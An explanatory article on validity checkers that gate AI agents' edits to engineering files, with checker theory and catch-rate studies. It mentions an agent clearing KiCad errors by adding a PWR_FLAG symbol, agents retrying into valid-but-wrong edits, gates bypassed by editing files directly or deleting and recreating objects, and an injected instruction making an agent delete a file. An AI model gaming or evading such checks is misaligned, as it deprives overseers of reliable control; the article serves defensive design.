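# Validity checkers as a safeguard when AI agents edit engineering files

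## What it means to check an edit before it is saved

A *structured engineering artifact* is a machine-readable design or configuration with a defined format and defined relations between its parts, such as a three-dimensional model of a bracket, a wiring diagram for a circuit board, or a text file that describes a company's servers. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps, now edit these artifacts directly. A *validity checker* is a program that accepts or rejects an artifact according to fixed rules about its format or engineering domain. People wrote many of these checkers before AI agents existed, to catch human mistakes. Checking an agent's edit before it is saved is an obvious precaution, but how much harm it prevents depends on what the checker's rules test.

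### The artifacts and how agents edit them

A parametric CAD (computer-aided design) model stores a part as sketches, dimensions and operations, and the software recomputes the shape whenever a dimension changes. A building model in the Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), an open standard for exchanging building data, stores walls, doors and rooms as typed entities with explicit relationships. For example, a door fills an opening, and the opening cuts through a wall. A circuit schematic shows components and the electrical connections, or nets, between their pins. Software compiles it into a netlist, which lists the pins on each net. Infrastructure-as-code files, such as those for Terraform or Amazon's CloudFormation, describe servers, networks and storage for a cloud provider to create. A database schema defines a database's tables, the type of each column and the links between tables.

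Changing one part of such a file often requires changes elsewhere. In *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of moving a wall, which may also require moving its doors and windows and redrawing the boundaries of the adjacent rooms.

Some agents call ready-made tools that each perform one operation, while others write and run a short program. In the IFC system of Zhang and colleagues, the agent's only tool runs Python code on the loaded building model. Changes persist only if the code calls `commit()`, which saves a numbered snapshot each time so that an operator can roll back. Similar libraries exist for schematics, such as kicad-sch-api, a third-party package that edits files of the open-source circuit editor KiCad. Its *Electrical Rules Check (ERC) User Guide* shows a script of a few lines that loads a schematic, runs a set of electrical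 checks and prints the errors. A script that omits the line for the checks edits the file without checking it.

### From proposal to deployment

The *write path* is the series of steps between an agent proposing an edit and the edit taking effect. A *gate* is a checker on that path whose rejection prevents the save. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across a cluster of machines, has a built-in gate. Suppose an agent wants to delete an entry from a list in a configuration object. It sends the changed object to the cluster's API server, which checks it against the rules that the object's designers wrote. If a rule fails, the server rejects the request, leaves the stored object unchanged and returns an error message. The agent can then read the message and try something else. If every rule passes, the server stores the changed object and the cluster starts to act on it.

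A *state check* looks only at the artifact after the edit. Kubernetes (2022) gives the example of a rule that two sets in an object must have no member in common. A *transition check* compares the artifact before and after the edit. Google Open Source Blog's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023) lists several, including `self == oldSelf`, which keeps a required field at its first value. Another, `self.all(x, x in oldSelf)`, is meant to let a set grow but never shrink. It requires every member of the new set to belong to the old one, so it blocks additions and lets an agent delete members. The correct rule is `oldSelf.all(x, x in self)`. The server runs transition checks only when both an old and a new value exist, so an agent that deletes an object and creates it again never triggers them.

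Teams with more elaborate rules can attach an admission webhook, an outside program that the API server consults before it saves an edit. According to *KEP-2876*, the Kubernetes design proposal for the built-in rules, if the webhook fails, the server must either let requests skip the check or refuse them, and refusing them can disrupt the cluster's control system.

The error message also matters, because the agent uses it to correct its edit. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes IaCGen, a system in which a language model writes CloudFormation templates. After a failure, the model first receives only the name of the stage that failed. If two attempts with that information fail, it receives the full error text, for instance that the parameter `KeyName` must have a value.

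An engineering file can be saved long before it is used. A cloud template may wait in a repository until a pipeline deploys it. A schematic goes to a design review, where colleagues compare it with the manufacturers' datasheets, and then to fabrication. A mistake that reaches fabrication means a new manufacturing run, which, according to *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), usually costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes a delay of weeks to months. Electronics tools also tend to report errors without blocking the save. In KiCad, the user starts the electrical check with a button, and the editor saves the schematic whatever the result. The check can block a faulty edit only if someone builds it into the step that writes the file.

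### Levels of checking

Checks can be ordered by how much information they need beyond the file itself. Parsing needs only the format's grammar. A parser turns a file's characters into a data structure and fails if, say, a bracket is unmatched. A *linter* is a program that scans a file for errors and suspicious patterns without running it. Linters work at this level and the next few.

A *schema* formally describes the fields an artifact must or may have, and the permitted types and ranges of their values. A database schema, for example, does this for rows of data. A *schema check* tests a file against that description. A *type checker* does something similar for program code. Before the code runs, it verifies that each expression produces a type of value allowed where it is used, which catches errors such as text where a number is required. Language models often break schemas by inventing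 fields. In the IaCGen experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the second most common error was a property that the relevant Amazon service does not have.

A file can satisfy its schema and still contain invalid links, so reference checks test that each link leads to something that exists and makes sense. For example, a customer number in a table of orders must match a row in the table of customers. In the IFC project, a language model placed a storey inside itself. Software that computes a building's geometry never finishes on such a file, so the checker looks for these loops before it tests any shapes.

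*Domain rules* come from the engineering field itself, such as a minimum wall thickness for a moulded part. Circuit design has two long-established sets. An *electrical rule check* (ERC) looks for connection errors in a schematic, such as unconnected pins, shorted nets and two outputs driving one wire. A *design rule check* (DRC) tests the physical layout of the board, including the width of the copper traces, the clearance between them and the size of the drill holes. In *A Love Letter to... KiCAD ERC*, a 2026 conference talk, the electronics engineer Eve Redero describes ERC as a set of heuristics that check the netlist without simulating the circuit, similar to software warnings. ERC can catch a typing slip in a label, such as `VDD_3V3` in one place and `VDD-3V3` in another, which left the processor without power on a board Redero once had manufactured.

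How much else the check catches depends on what the component library declares about each pin. According to Redero, just over half of the roughly 534,000 pins in KiCad 8's standard library have the type "bidirectional" and about 2% have the type "output", so the rule against joining two outputs rarely applies. The check can miss swapped transmit and receive lines, an error Redero has also had manufactured twice, unless the designer marks the transmit pins as outputs.

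A *dry run* computes what an edit would do without doing it. Terraform, for example, can print the resources it would create, change or destroy. A circuit simulator does something similar for a schematic by solving the circuit's equations. Both need facts from outside the file, such as the current contents of the cloud account or a model of each component. IaCGen goes further and deploys each template to an empty test account, because some faults appear only during deployment. For example, a template that names an outdated machine image can have valid syntax and pass the linter, but the provider will fail to build the server.

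None of the levels so far compares the edit with the request. An *intent check* tests that the edit made the requested change. A *dependency check* tests that the parts which must follow the change did follow it. A *preservation check* tests that nothing outside the permitted set changed. Zhang and colleagues wrote all three for IFC, each against a specification of the task. For an instruction to move a wall by 0.75 m, the intent check measures how far the wall moved and allows an error of 2 cm. The dependency check requires the wall's openings to move by the same amount and the room boundary to meet the new wall face. The preservation check lists every element and relationship that differs between the old model and the new one, and fails if the edit altered anything unrelated to the task. Some edits can't be judged without the specification. For example, IFC permits an opening to remain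 after someone deletes its door, so whether the leftover opening is correct depends on the instruction. In this project the checkers score finished edits. They could also be used to block bad edits before they are saved, but someone would first have to turn each free-form instruction into a specification.

### Harmful edits and the two kinds of error

A *harmful edit* is one that would cause damage, an outage, lost data or a broken requirement if it took effect. A *false accept* is a harmful edit that the checker lets through, and a *false reject* is a harmless edit that it refuses.

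False rejects are easy to find. Two types of error in the IaCGen log, one for spaces inside brackets and one for a substitution function with no variables to substitute, made up about 6% of all errors, though neither fault would stop a template from deploying. KiCad's manual describes another case, in which ERC reports that nothing drives the power pins on a board powered through a connector, although the wiring is sound. The designer clears the error by attaching a symbol named `PWR_FLAG` to the net. Redero shows that this fix can create a false accept, because ERC then no longer reports a filter component that really does lack a supply. An agent whose only feedback is the error list has every reason to add such a flag.

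### One wrong resistor

A voltage regulator turns a higher supply voltage into a steady lower one. In a common adjustable type, two resistors in series run from the output to ground, R1 above and R2 below, and the point between them feeds a pin on the chip. The chip adjusts its output until that pin sits at a fixed reference voltage, Vref. The current through R2 is then Vref/R2, practically the same current flows through R1, and the voltages across the two resistors add up to the output:

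Vout = Vref × (1 + R1/R2)

Texas Instruments (2008) gives this relation, with different resistor labels, in a regulator datasheet. The TPS62933, a newer regulator, has a reference voltage of 0.8 V, and Texas Instruments (2021) recommends 10 kΩ for R2. With R1 at 31.6 kΩ, the output is 0.8 × 4.16, or about 3.33 V, which suits a 3.3 V supply line. If an agent changes R1 to 52.3 kΩ, the output becomes 0.8 × 6.23, or about 4.98 V.

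Whether that does harm depends on what else draws power from the line. Texas Instruments (2016) gives 4.1 V as the absolute maximum supply for the CC1350, a wireless microcontroller. Microchip's *Absolute Maximum Electrical Characteristics* sets a limit of 4.0 V for another chip. Both companies warn of permanent damage above these limits, so the edit is harmful if either chip is on the line.

| Level | What the test finds | Result |
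|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A well-formed file | Pass |
| Schema | A positive resistance within the recommended 10 to 300 kΩ | Pass |
| References | The same pins on the same nets | Pass |
| Electrical rule check | Two resistors with passive pins and no loose ends | Pass |
| Design rule check | The same footprint and the same copper | Pass |
| Simulation | 4.98 V at the output | Fails only if someone has stated a limit |
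| Intent, dependency, preservation | Depends on the request | See below |

A tighter range in the schema does not work, because 52.3 kΩ is wrong only in relation to the other parts on the line. In the 5 V reference design that Texas Instruments (2021) publishes for the same chip, R1 is 53.6 kΩ and R2 is 10.2 kΩ, so a range narrow enough to reject 52.3 kΩ would also reject correct 5 V boards.

The electrical rules don't help either. The connection matrix in Altium, a commercial circuit editor, normally treats two output pins on one net as an error, but not two passive pins, which are the kind resistors have. None of the checks in KiCad's list computes a voltage. Dumont and colleagues name this case, feedback resistors that give the wrong output, as one that existing design tools cannot verify.

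Simulation can calculate the 4.98 V output, but an engineer must supply component models and inputs, and must also specify that the line may not exceed, say, 3.6 V. Given that limit, a short domain rule could do the same check without a simulator. It would find the regulator and its two resistors, compute the output, and compare it with the lowest supply limit among the chips on the net. However, the reference voltage and supply limits are in datasheets and may not be in the schematic.

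The same edit can pass or fail a check against the request, depending on what the request was. If the instruction was to set the line to 3.3 V, an intent check that computes the output rejects the edit. If it was to add a capacitor elsewhere on the board, the preservation check rejects the edit because R1 was outside the permitted set. If the user asked for a 5 V line, the intent check passes, and the dependency check has to detect that a chip with a 4.1 V limit did not change along with the supply. If the user typed "set R1 to 52.3 kΩ", the intent and preservation checks both pass, and only a dependency rule about supply limits can reject the edit.

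Without such a rule, this is a *valid-but-wrong edit*, one that passes every check applied to it but still does harm or fails to do what was asked. The regulator's own protection would not trigger either. It acts when the feedback pin rises above 115% of the 0.8 V reference, but the wrong resistors hold that pin at exactly 0.8 V when the output is at the wrong voltage, 4.98 V. The later design review could still catch the error, but only if the reviewer calculates the output voltage from the resistor values.

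An agent that changes nothing can also produce a valid but wrong result. If the original file was valid, the unchanged file passes every validity test. In the IFC system, it passes even if the original had errors, because the validity checker counts only errors that the edit introduced. It also passes the preservation check. Only the intent check detects that the requested work wasn't done. Validity and intent results can differ widely. For example, a small untrained model passed the validity check on 97.8% of the IFC tasks but the intent check on 19.5%.

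## What theory says a checker can and cannot guarantee

In the IFC tests, most of the small model's edits that the checker accepted failed to carry out the instruction. This can happen even if the checker has no bugs, because any guarantee it gives covers only the property it was written to check.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* for a property P, such as "no two output pins share a net", if every artifact it accepts has P (no false accepts). It is *complete* for P if it accepts every artifact that has P (no false rejects). Achieving both is difficult, but either alone is trivial, since a program that rejects everything is sound for any P and a program that accepts everything is complete.

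A checker is sound or complete only with respect to a stated property P. KiCad's rule about outputs is sound for "no two pins *declared* as outputs share a net", which a short loop over the netlist can check. It is unsound for "no two pins that drive a voltage share a net", because many pins in the library are typed "bidirectional" rather than "output". For "false accept" to mean what matters to an engineer, P would have to be "does no harm if it takes effect", and nobody has fully written down that property for any engineering format.

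### What Milner's theorem excludes

In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, Milner (1978) proved what is probably the best-known soundness result for a checker, in this case a type checker. Its slogan is that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", where "wrong" has a narrow technical meaning.

Milner used a tiny language in which a program can define functions, apply them, name values and choose between two branches. To model run-time failure, Milner added a value called `wrong`. A program yields `wrong` only when the condition of an if-expression is something other than true or false, or when the program tries to apply something that isn't a function, such as the number 3. The proof shows, for each construct in the language, that if the parts of an expression have values that match their types, so does the whole. The value `wrong` has no type, so a well-typed expression can't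 produce it.

Type checking does not rule out other failures. A well-typed program may run forever, because Milner's definitions assign every type to a computation that never finishes. It may also compute the wrong number. For example, a function that calculates the regulator's output voltage but swaps the two resistors has the same type as the correct function. With resistors of 31.6 kΩ and 10 kΩ, it returns 1.05 V instead of 3.33 V.

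The checker also rejects some good programs. Milner's type rules require both branches of an if-expression to have valid types, so they reject "if true then 3, else apply 3 to 4", although this program always returns 3. The paper's more practical example is a function that applies a given operation to both members of a pair. Using it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of words together would work, but the rules require both members to have the same type. The programmer can avoid the problem by writing out the reversal for each member. Milner was unsure how much of a burden such restrictions were in practice.

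A second theorem in the paper shows that if the checking algorithm accepts a program, a valid assignment of types exists. Milner thought the converse was probably true but had no simple proof. So the algorithm is sound for both "this program has a valid typing" and "this program never yields `wrong`", but it is probably complete for the first and definitely incomplete for the second. Milner also reported, without giving a count, that after nearly two years the checker for the language ML was trapping "a significant proportion of programming errors".

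### Rice's theorem and where it applies

Better engineering can reduce the number of good programs that a type checker rejects, but a theorem from computability theory shows that it can't reduce the number to zero without letting bad ones in. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) considered sets of whole numbers that a program can list. He proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide from the listing program whether its set has that property. In its usual modern form, the theorem is that no algorithm can decide any property of what programs compute if some programs have the property and others lack it.

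No tool can always tell whether a program squares its input. Suppose one could. For any program A and input i, we could write a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares its input exactly when A finishes on i, so the tool could also tell whether any program finishes on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

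A checker that always returns a verdict on the behaviour of programs in a general-purpose language will therefore produce false accepts, false rejects or both. A checker can instead return "don't know", but a gate must then still either save or refuse the edit. Type checkers mostly err towards false rejects. Many linters make both kinds of error and are useful mainly for catching common mistakes.

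Rice noted that special methods still exist for particular functions. His theorem is also only about programs, and most engineering files are not programs. A netlist is a finite list of pins and nets, so a checker can decide exactly whether two declared outputs are on the same net. The theorem does apply when a file contains general-purpose code, such as a CAD model generated by a Python script, a database schema with stored procedures, or a cloud configuration that runs a shell script on each new server. It also applies when someone wants to approve an agent's editing script before running it.

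Some finite problems are decidable but too large to finish. A digital circuit with 64 one-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, and trying them all at a million per second would take over 580,000 years. Engineers use cleverer methods, but those don't always succeed.

None of this explains the wrong resistor, where the sum was easy and the checkers only lacked a limit.

### What a gate can enforce by watching

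A gate can check each step of an agent's program as it comes and stop any step that breaks a rule, without predicting what the program will do. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules this method can enforce. In Schneider's model, a run is a sequence of steps, and a monitor ends the run when the next step would violate the policy. The monitor's decision can depend on the history of the current run, but not on later steps or on what the program would have done in other circumstances.

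An enforceable policy must meet three conditions. It must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run has become unacceptable, no later step may make it acceptable again. Finally, every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some specified bad thing never happens.

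Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first read moves it to the second state, which has no permitted transition for a send, so an attempt to send ends the run. A rule that an agent may not delete a database table before taking a backup has the same structure.

A monitor that can only block actions can't guarantee that something good will happen. Schneider considers a seller who has taken a customer's money. The monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, after an agent moves a wall, a gate could refuse every edit except moving the door. If the agent stops before moving the door, the saved model has a door in the wrong place. Refusing the wall move would make the task impossible in any tool that moves one object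 at a time.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold steps back. Their monitors, called *edit automata*, can suppress or insert steps. The monitor lets the program continue as though its steps had taken effect, keeps them in a buffer, and releases them once the sequence so far obeys the policy, similar to how databases handle transactions. Ligatti and colleagues require such a monitor to be *sound*, which for them means that whatever it releases obeys the policy, and *transparent*, which means that a run that was already valid has the same effect after monitoring.

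With this method, the gate can hold the wall move until the door has moved too, then save both. If the agent stops halfway, the stored model stays unchanged. The IFC system that uses `commit()` already holds edits back until that call, so a checker there could enforce rules about finished edits that a step-by-step gate can't.

The method works for policies under which a valid run keeps returning to a valid state. Ligatti and colleagues give a case where it fails. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens, but it always opens the next one before closing the previous one. Every resource is eventually closed, but after the start at least one is always open, so a monitor that waits until all are closed never releases anything. Several agents making overlapping edits to one building model could cause the same deadlock.

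Some steps also can't wait in a buffer. A monitor can't hold back an email if the program needs the reply to continue. Similarly, it can't hold back a request to a cloud provider for a new server if the agent needs that server's network address to write the next line of its configuration. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

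Schneider notes that ruling out more runs never violates a safety property. A gate that refuses every edit therefore satisfies every safety property, so a count of the harmful edits a gate blocks means little without a count of the useful edits it blocks. Schneider also notes that a formal rule about sending messages covers only the operations it defines as sending, so a program with another way to send messages can use it without violating the rule. Similarly, an agent that can open a schematic in a text editor can bypass any gate in the schematic library.

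### Clark and Wilson on records and the real world

Many records have to agree with something outside the computer, as well as meet requirements on the file or the sequence of edits. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, made this distinction central to *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Their paper prompted a workshop on data integrity in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

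Clark and Wilson started from double-entry bookkeeping, in which a clerk records each payment as two entries that must balance. They generalized this to the *well-formed transaction*. Users may change protected data only through approved procedures, each of which keeps valid data valid. A separate program, the *integrity verification procedure*, tests whether the data are valid at a given moment. If the data pass once and every later change goes through an approved procedure, the data stay valid by induction.

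For engineering files, the verification procedure is a state check, and the approved procedures resemble the ready-made tools that some agents call. Under the model, such tools are preferable to free-form scripts because an engineer can examine a "move wall" tool once and then rely on it. Every new Python script needs its own approval, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for granting that approval.

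Clark and Wilson also wanted different people to do different parts of a job. The person who approves a procedure, for example, must not also run it. An agent that clears an electrical error by adding KiCad's `PWR_FLAG` symbol breaks this rule because it has approved its own work.

The work is divided because balanced books can still be false. If a clerk correctly makes both entries for a purchase that never took place, the accounts are internally consistent but false. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge page on the model, gives the example of a stock list. A person can compare the list with the actual stock, but the verification procedure can't, because a computer usually has no direct access to the warehouse. Clark and Wilson addressed this indirectly. If one employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third pays the invoice, a false record requires all three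 to collude.

Engineering files have the same weakness. A building model may give a doorway as 900 mm wide when the builders left 850 mm, and every relation inside the file will still hold. A schematic may assign pin 4 of a chip to the wrong function because someone misread the datasheet. To catch these errors, somebody has to check the file against an outside source, such as the doorway itself or the datasheet. A second agent that works only from the same file can't do this, so splitting the work between two agents gives less protection than Clark and Wilson's division of work between people.

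### Why a checker without the request must err

The user's request is also outside the file. In this case, an argument from three premises shows that a checker makes mistakes no matter how well it is written.

1. The checker's verdict depends only on the artifact. If the same artifact arrives twice, it gets the same verdict twice.
2. Some artifact is right for one request and wrong for another.
3. Both requests can occur.

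By the first premise, the checker gives that artifact the same verdict under both requests. If it accepts, it makes a false accept under the request for which the artifact is wrong, and if it refuses, it makes a false reject under the other. So it errs in at least one case. The same argument applies to a transition check, with the artifact replaced by a pair of files, the one before the edit and the one after.

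The regulator board with the larger R1 satisfies the second premise, since it suits a request for 5 V but not one for 3.3 V. Research on AI agent security contains similar cases. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for limiting what agents may do, gives the example of a call that sends money, which is proper if the user asked to refund a friend but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) uses the example of deleting emails, which may clear out junk or destroy records.

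The second premise is false for many artifacts, and a checker can do very well on those. No sensible request calls for a file that doesn't parse, and two outputs driving the same wire are almost never intended. Rules work best on edits like these, which would be wrong whatever the user asked for.

The argument also doesn't give an error rate. Suppose the same edited board comes up 100 times, and the user wanted it in 95 of them. A checker that can't see the request does best by accepting the board every time, which makes it wrong 5 times. If the split were 50–50, any such checker would be wrong half the time. In general, it makes at least as many errors on an artifact as there are cases in the smaller group, wanted or unwanted. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on how often agents produce a plausible file for the wrong request, which has to be measured.

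### Giving the checker the request

An intent check drops the first premise, so the argument above no longer applies, but the check needs a specification of what the user intends. *Sapien* automatically derives a policy from the user's prompt and enforces it on the agent's tool calls. Because the prompt is in ordinary language, translating it into a policy requires a language model, which can misread the prompt just as the agent can.

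Sometimes the request itself is ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4 and another expects 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once. Even with the full text of the request, a checker can't determine which result the user wants, so the argument from unseen intent applies again, with two intentions in place of two requests.

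Specifications can also be too weak without anyone noticing. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both inputs and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". An empty list satisfies it for any inputs, because nothing in it requires the common elements to appear. Automated tests with deliberately altered outputs exposed the gap. (Lahiri calls such a specification sound but incomplete, meaning that it rejects no correct program but fails to reject some incorrect ones. For a checker, in the usage here, that is *complete but unsound*.)

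Machine-checked proof limits where bugs can occur but doesn't eliminate them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. The bugs were in the specifications, in the unverified code connecting the proved parts to the rest of the computer, and in supporting tools. In more than eight months of work, the team found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves.

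A checker that tests whether an edit matches the user's intent also needs the user's original instruction, because the agent's own account of the task may reflect an attacker's instruction instead. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) compares two agents that each delete the file with ID 13. The first follows a legitimate instruction, while the second follows one it read in an untrusted document that an attacker had prepared. A test of whether the deletion serves the agent's current objective passes both times, because the attacker has replaced the second agent's objective.

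Still, a specification such as "this line must stay below 3.6 V" is much easier to inspect than a schematic with a thousand components. An incomplete specification can also be useful. Lahiri cites an experiment in which language models wrote conditions from plain-language descriptions, and those conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects.

A checker can also prompt the user to clarify an ambiguous request. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and prompts the user to choose the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the same gain may not carry over to schematics. But the method suits sentences with two possible readings,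 because only the user can say which one they meant.

### The arithmetic of filtering

How much a checker helps depends on its rules and on what happens after it refuses an edit. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 100 edits, 20 of which are harmful. The checker refuses only the 8 harmful edits that break a rule. It accepts the other 12 harmful edits because they are valid, though wrong.

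| What happens to the 8 refused edits | Edits accepted | Harmful edits accepted | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no checker, so all are saved | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| The agent drops them | 92 | 12 | 13% |
| The agent retries; 4 become correct and 4 become valid but wrong | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| The agent retries; all 8 become valid but wrong | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The checker makes the same 8 refusals in each of the last three rows. In the last row, they prevent no harm and make 8 faults harder to find, because those faults no longer trigger an error message.

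For the general case, let *h* be the harmful share of the proposed edits, *c* the share of harmful edits that break a rule, and *w* the share of refused edits that come back valid but wrong. If the agent always retries until the checker accepts, the harmful share of accepted edits is

h × (1 − c × (1 − w))

With h = 0.2, c = 0.4 and w = 0.5, this gives 0.16. Halving the agent's rate of bad repairs, to w = 0.25, lowers the result to 0.14, and so does raising c to 0.6 with w still at 0.5. So a clear error message that leads to a proper repair can help as much as a large set of new rules.

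Retrying refused edits always lets through at least as many harmful edits as dropping them, but it also gets more work done. About 13% of the 92 edits that passed the first time were harmful, so retrying lowers the harmful share only if the rate among repaired edits is below that. If an edit changes a supply voltage on a board about to go to fabrication, a team might well prefer to call an engineer instead of retrying.

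False rejects can add harm. Suppose the checker also rejects 5 harmless edits, and the agent, trying to satisfy it, turns one of them into a harmful edit that passes. The harmful total in the third row then rises from 16 to 17.

The refusal log doesn't show how many harmful edits the checker accepted. If the checker refused 8 of 100 edits, the other 92 could include 12 harmful ones, or none, or 50. To estimate the number, someone has to examine a sample of accepted edits by means other than the checker.

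A second checker helps only to the extent that its rules differ from the first's. Suppose it also catches 40% of harmful edits, independently of the first, and the agent drops any edit that either checker rejects. About 7 of the 20 harmful edits then get through, compared with 12 if both checkers test the same rules.

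## How many past human errors linters, type checkers and configuration rules would have caught

How much a gate helps depends on *c*, the share of harmful edits that break one of its rules. Software researchers have estimated something close to *c* for human mistakes, using errors that people made and later fixed. Version control keeps a program's past versions, so they can retrieve the one from just before a fix, run a checker on it and see whether the checker flags the fault. The share of faults a checker flags is its *catch rate*.

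The fixed version serves as a control, because a warning that appears both before and after the fix is probably unrelated to the error. Real errors make a better test than planted ones because, according to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022), planted bugs are usually small changes to a single instruction and are relatively easy to spot.

### Type checkers

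JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, does not check types before a program runs. Adding the number 3 to the text "0" produces the text "30". The type checkers TypeScript and Flow let programmers annotate each variable with its intended type, and they report any mismatches.

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, tested both checkers on 400 fixed bugs, drawn at random from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each bug, one of the three read the bug report and the fix, added type annotations to the part of the faulty program that the fix had changed, and ran the checkers. The annotations also had to be valid for the corrected program. Otherwise, wrongly declaring a number to be a true-or-false value would produce an error that counted as detecting the bug, whatever the bug was.

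Each checker flagged 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. They mostly flagged the same bugs, so using both would have caught only 63. TypeScript 2.0 introduced an option that reports an error when a value may be missing and the code doesn't allow for that. Because the previous version lacked this option, it would have caught 22 fewer bugs.

Of the bugs that neither checker caught, 78% were failures to implement what the program was supposed to do. Incorrect text, such as a wrong web address, was also common. A type checker accepts any text where text belongs, just as a schema check accepts any resistance within the permitted range.

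*An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with Python and its type checker mypy. The study counted a defect as caught only if mypy reported an error in the faulty version and none in the fixed one. Mypy caught 43 of the 400 reported defects, or 10.75%. However, 181 of the 400 reports described improvements or adaptations that the projects had labelled as defects. Of the 219 real faults, mypy caught 33, again 15%. The faults it caught most often were failures to handle a missing value.

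The JavaScript bugs came from 398 projects, but 101 of the 400 Python reports came from a single project, the automation tool Ansible.

### Bug detectors for Java

Java's compiler already checks types, so studies of Java measure what further checks add. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) tested three bug detectors, Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs, on 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects. These tools look for patterns that often indicate a mistake.

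The three tools produced 5,247 warnings. An automatic filter kept only those that were on a line changed by a bug's fix or that disappeared after the fix, which left 153 for the authors to read. Some matched only by coincidence, such as a warning about a missing `@Override` label on a multiplication function that had an unrelated bug. Others pointed to the actual bug, such as a warning that a calendar function ignored one of its inputs, which was the time zone. In total, the tools caught 27 of the 594 bugs, or 4.5%.

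Without that manual reading, tools can appear to catch far more defects. *To what extent could we detect field defects?* (Thung, Lucia and colleagues, 2014) studied 200 defects in three Java programs. It first counted a defect as at least partly caught if any of five tools flagged any of its faulty lines. By that measure, the tools together caught 64% of the defects in one program, 95% in another and 99% in the third. But they also flagged many sound lines. One tool, PMD, flagged on average 57% of all the lines in one program. In simulations, flagging a similar number of lines at random almost always did at least as well as PMD at covering all the faulty lines of a defect.

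Thung and colleagues then checked whether the warnings described the actual fault in the 78 defects that involved a single line. PMD flagged the faulty line in 77 of them but described the fault in only one.

*A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later and larger study, ran six tools on 1,425 bugs. The tools included newer versions of the same three detectors, and many of the bugs came from Defects4J, the collection that Habib and Pradel had also used. The study counted a bug as caught if a warning disappeared after the fix. The rates ranged from 0.3% for Semgrep, which concentrates on security, to 10.2% for PMD. Liu and colleagues also compared the kind of fault each warning described with the kind that had occurred, and by that measure no tool caught more than 12 bugs.

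| What counts as a catch | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A warning covers the faulty line | Thung and colleagues | 77 of 78 (PMD, the highest) |
| A warning disappears after the fix | Liu and colleagues | 146 of 1,425 (PMD, the highest) |
| A person judges that the warning matches the bug | Habib and Pradel | 27 of 594 (three tools together) |
| The warning describes the fault in a one-line defect | Thung and colleagues | 6 of 78 (FindBugs, the highest) |
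| The warning is of the same kind as the fault | Liu and colleagues | 12 of 1,425 (Error Prone and SonarQube, the highest) |

The stricter counts are more informative for a gate on an agent's edits. If the gate blocks a bad edit because of an unrelated style warning, the agent will fix the style and resubmit the same fault.

Most of the missed bugs had little to do with Java in general. Habib and Pradel judged 14 of the 20 they examined to be specific to the application, and Liu and colleagues judged 19 of 30 to be. In one such bug, a date library failed to read 29 February because it replaced the year it was given with a default year that wasn't a leap year. No general rule about Java code forbids replacing one year with another.

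More specific rules might catch many more errors. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarizes a study by Sahar Mehrpour and Thomas LaToza, who rewrote problems found in code review as rules. They estimated that rule-based tools might detect as many as three quarters of all bugs. This is an estimate of potential, since it is easier to write a rule for a defect that someone has already found. Still, it suggests that the low catch rates are due more to which rules people have written than to limits on what rules can express.

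### Legal and illegal configuration settings

Configuration files are more like engineering files than program code is, because they consist mostly of named settings with values. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examines 546 real configuration errors, 309 from customers of a commercial storage system and 237 from users of four open-source systems, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server.

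Wrong parameter values accounted for 70.0% to 85.5% of the errors, depending on the system. The others included incompatible software versions. Of the parameter mistakes, 38.1% to 53.7% were *illegal*, meaning that the value broke a rule for that setting, and the remaining 46.3% to 61.9% were legal but wrong. Illegal settings therefore made up somewhere between 27% and 46% of all the errors (multiplying the low ends of the two ranges, then the high ends).

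*Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* (2020) describes valid settings that, like the 52.3 kΩ resistor, cause trouble only in combination with certain other settings, inputs or surroundings.

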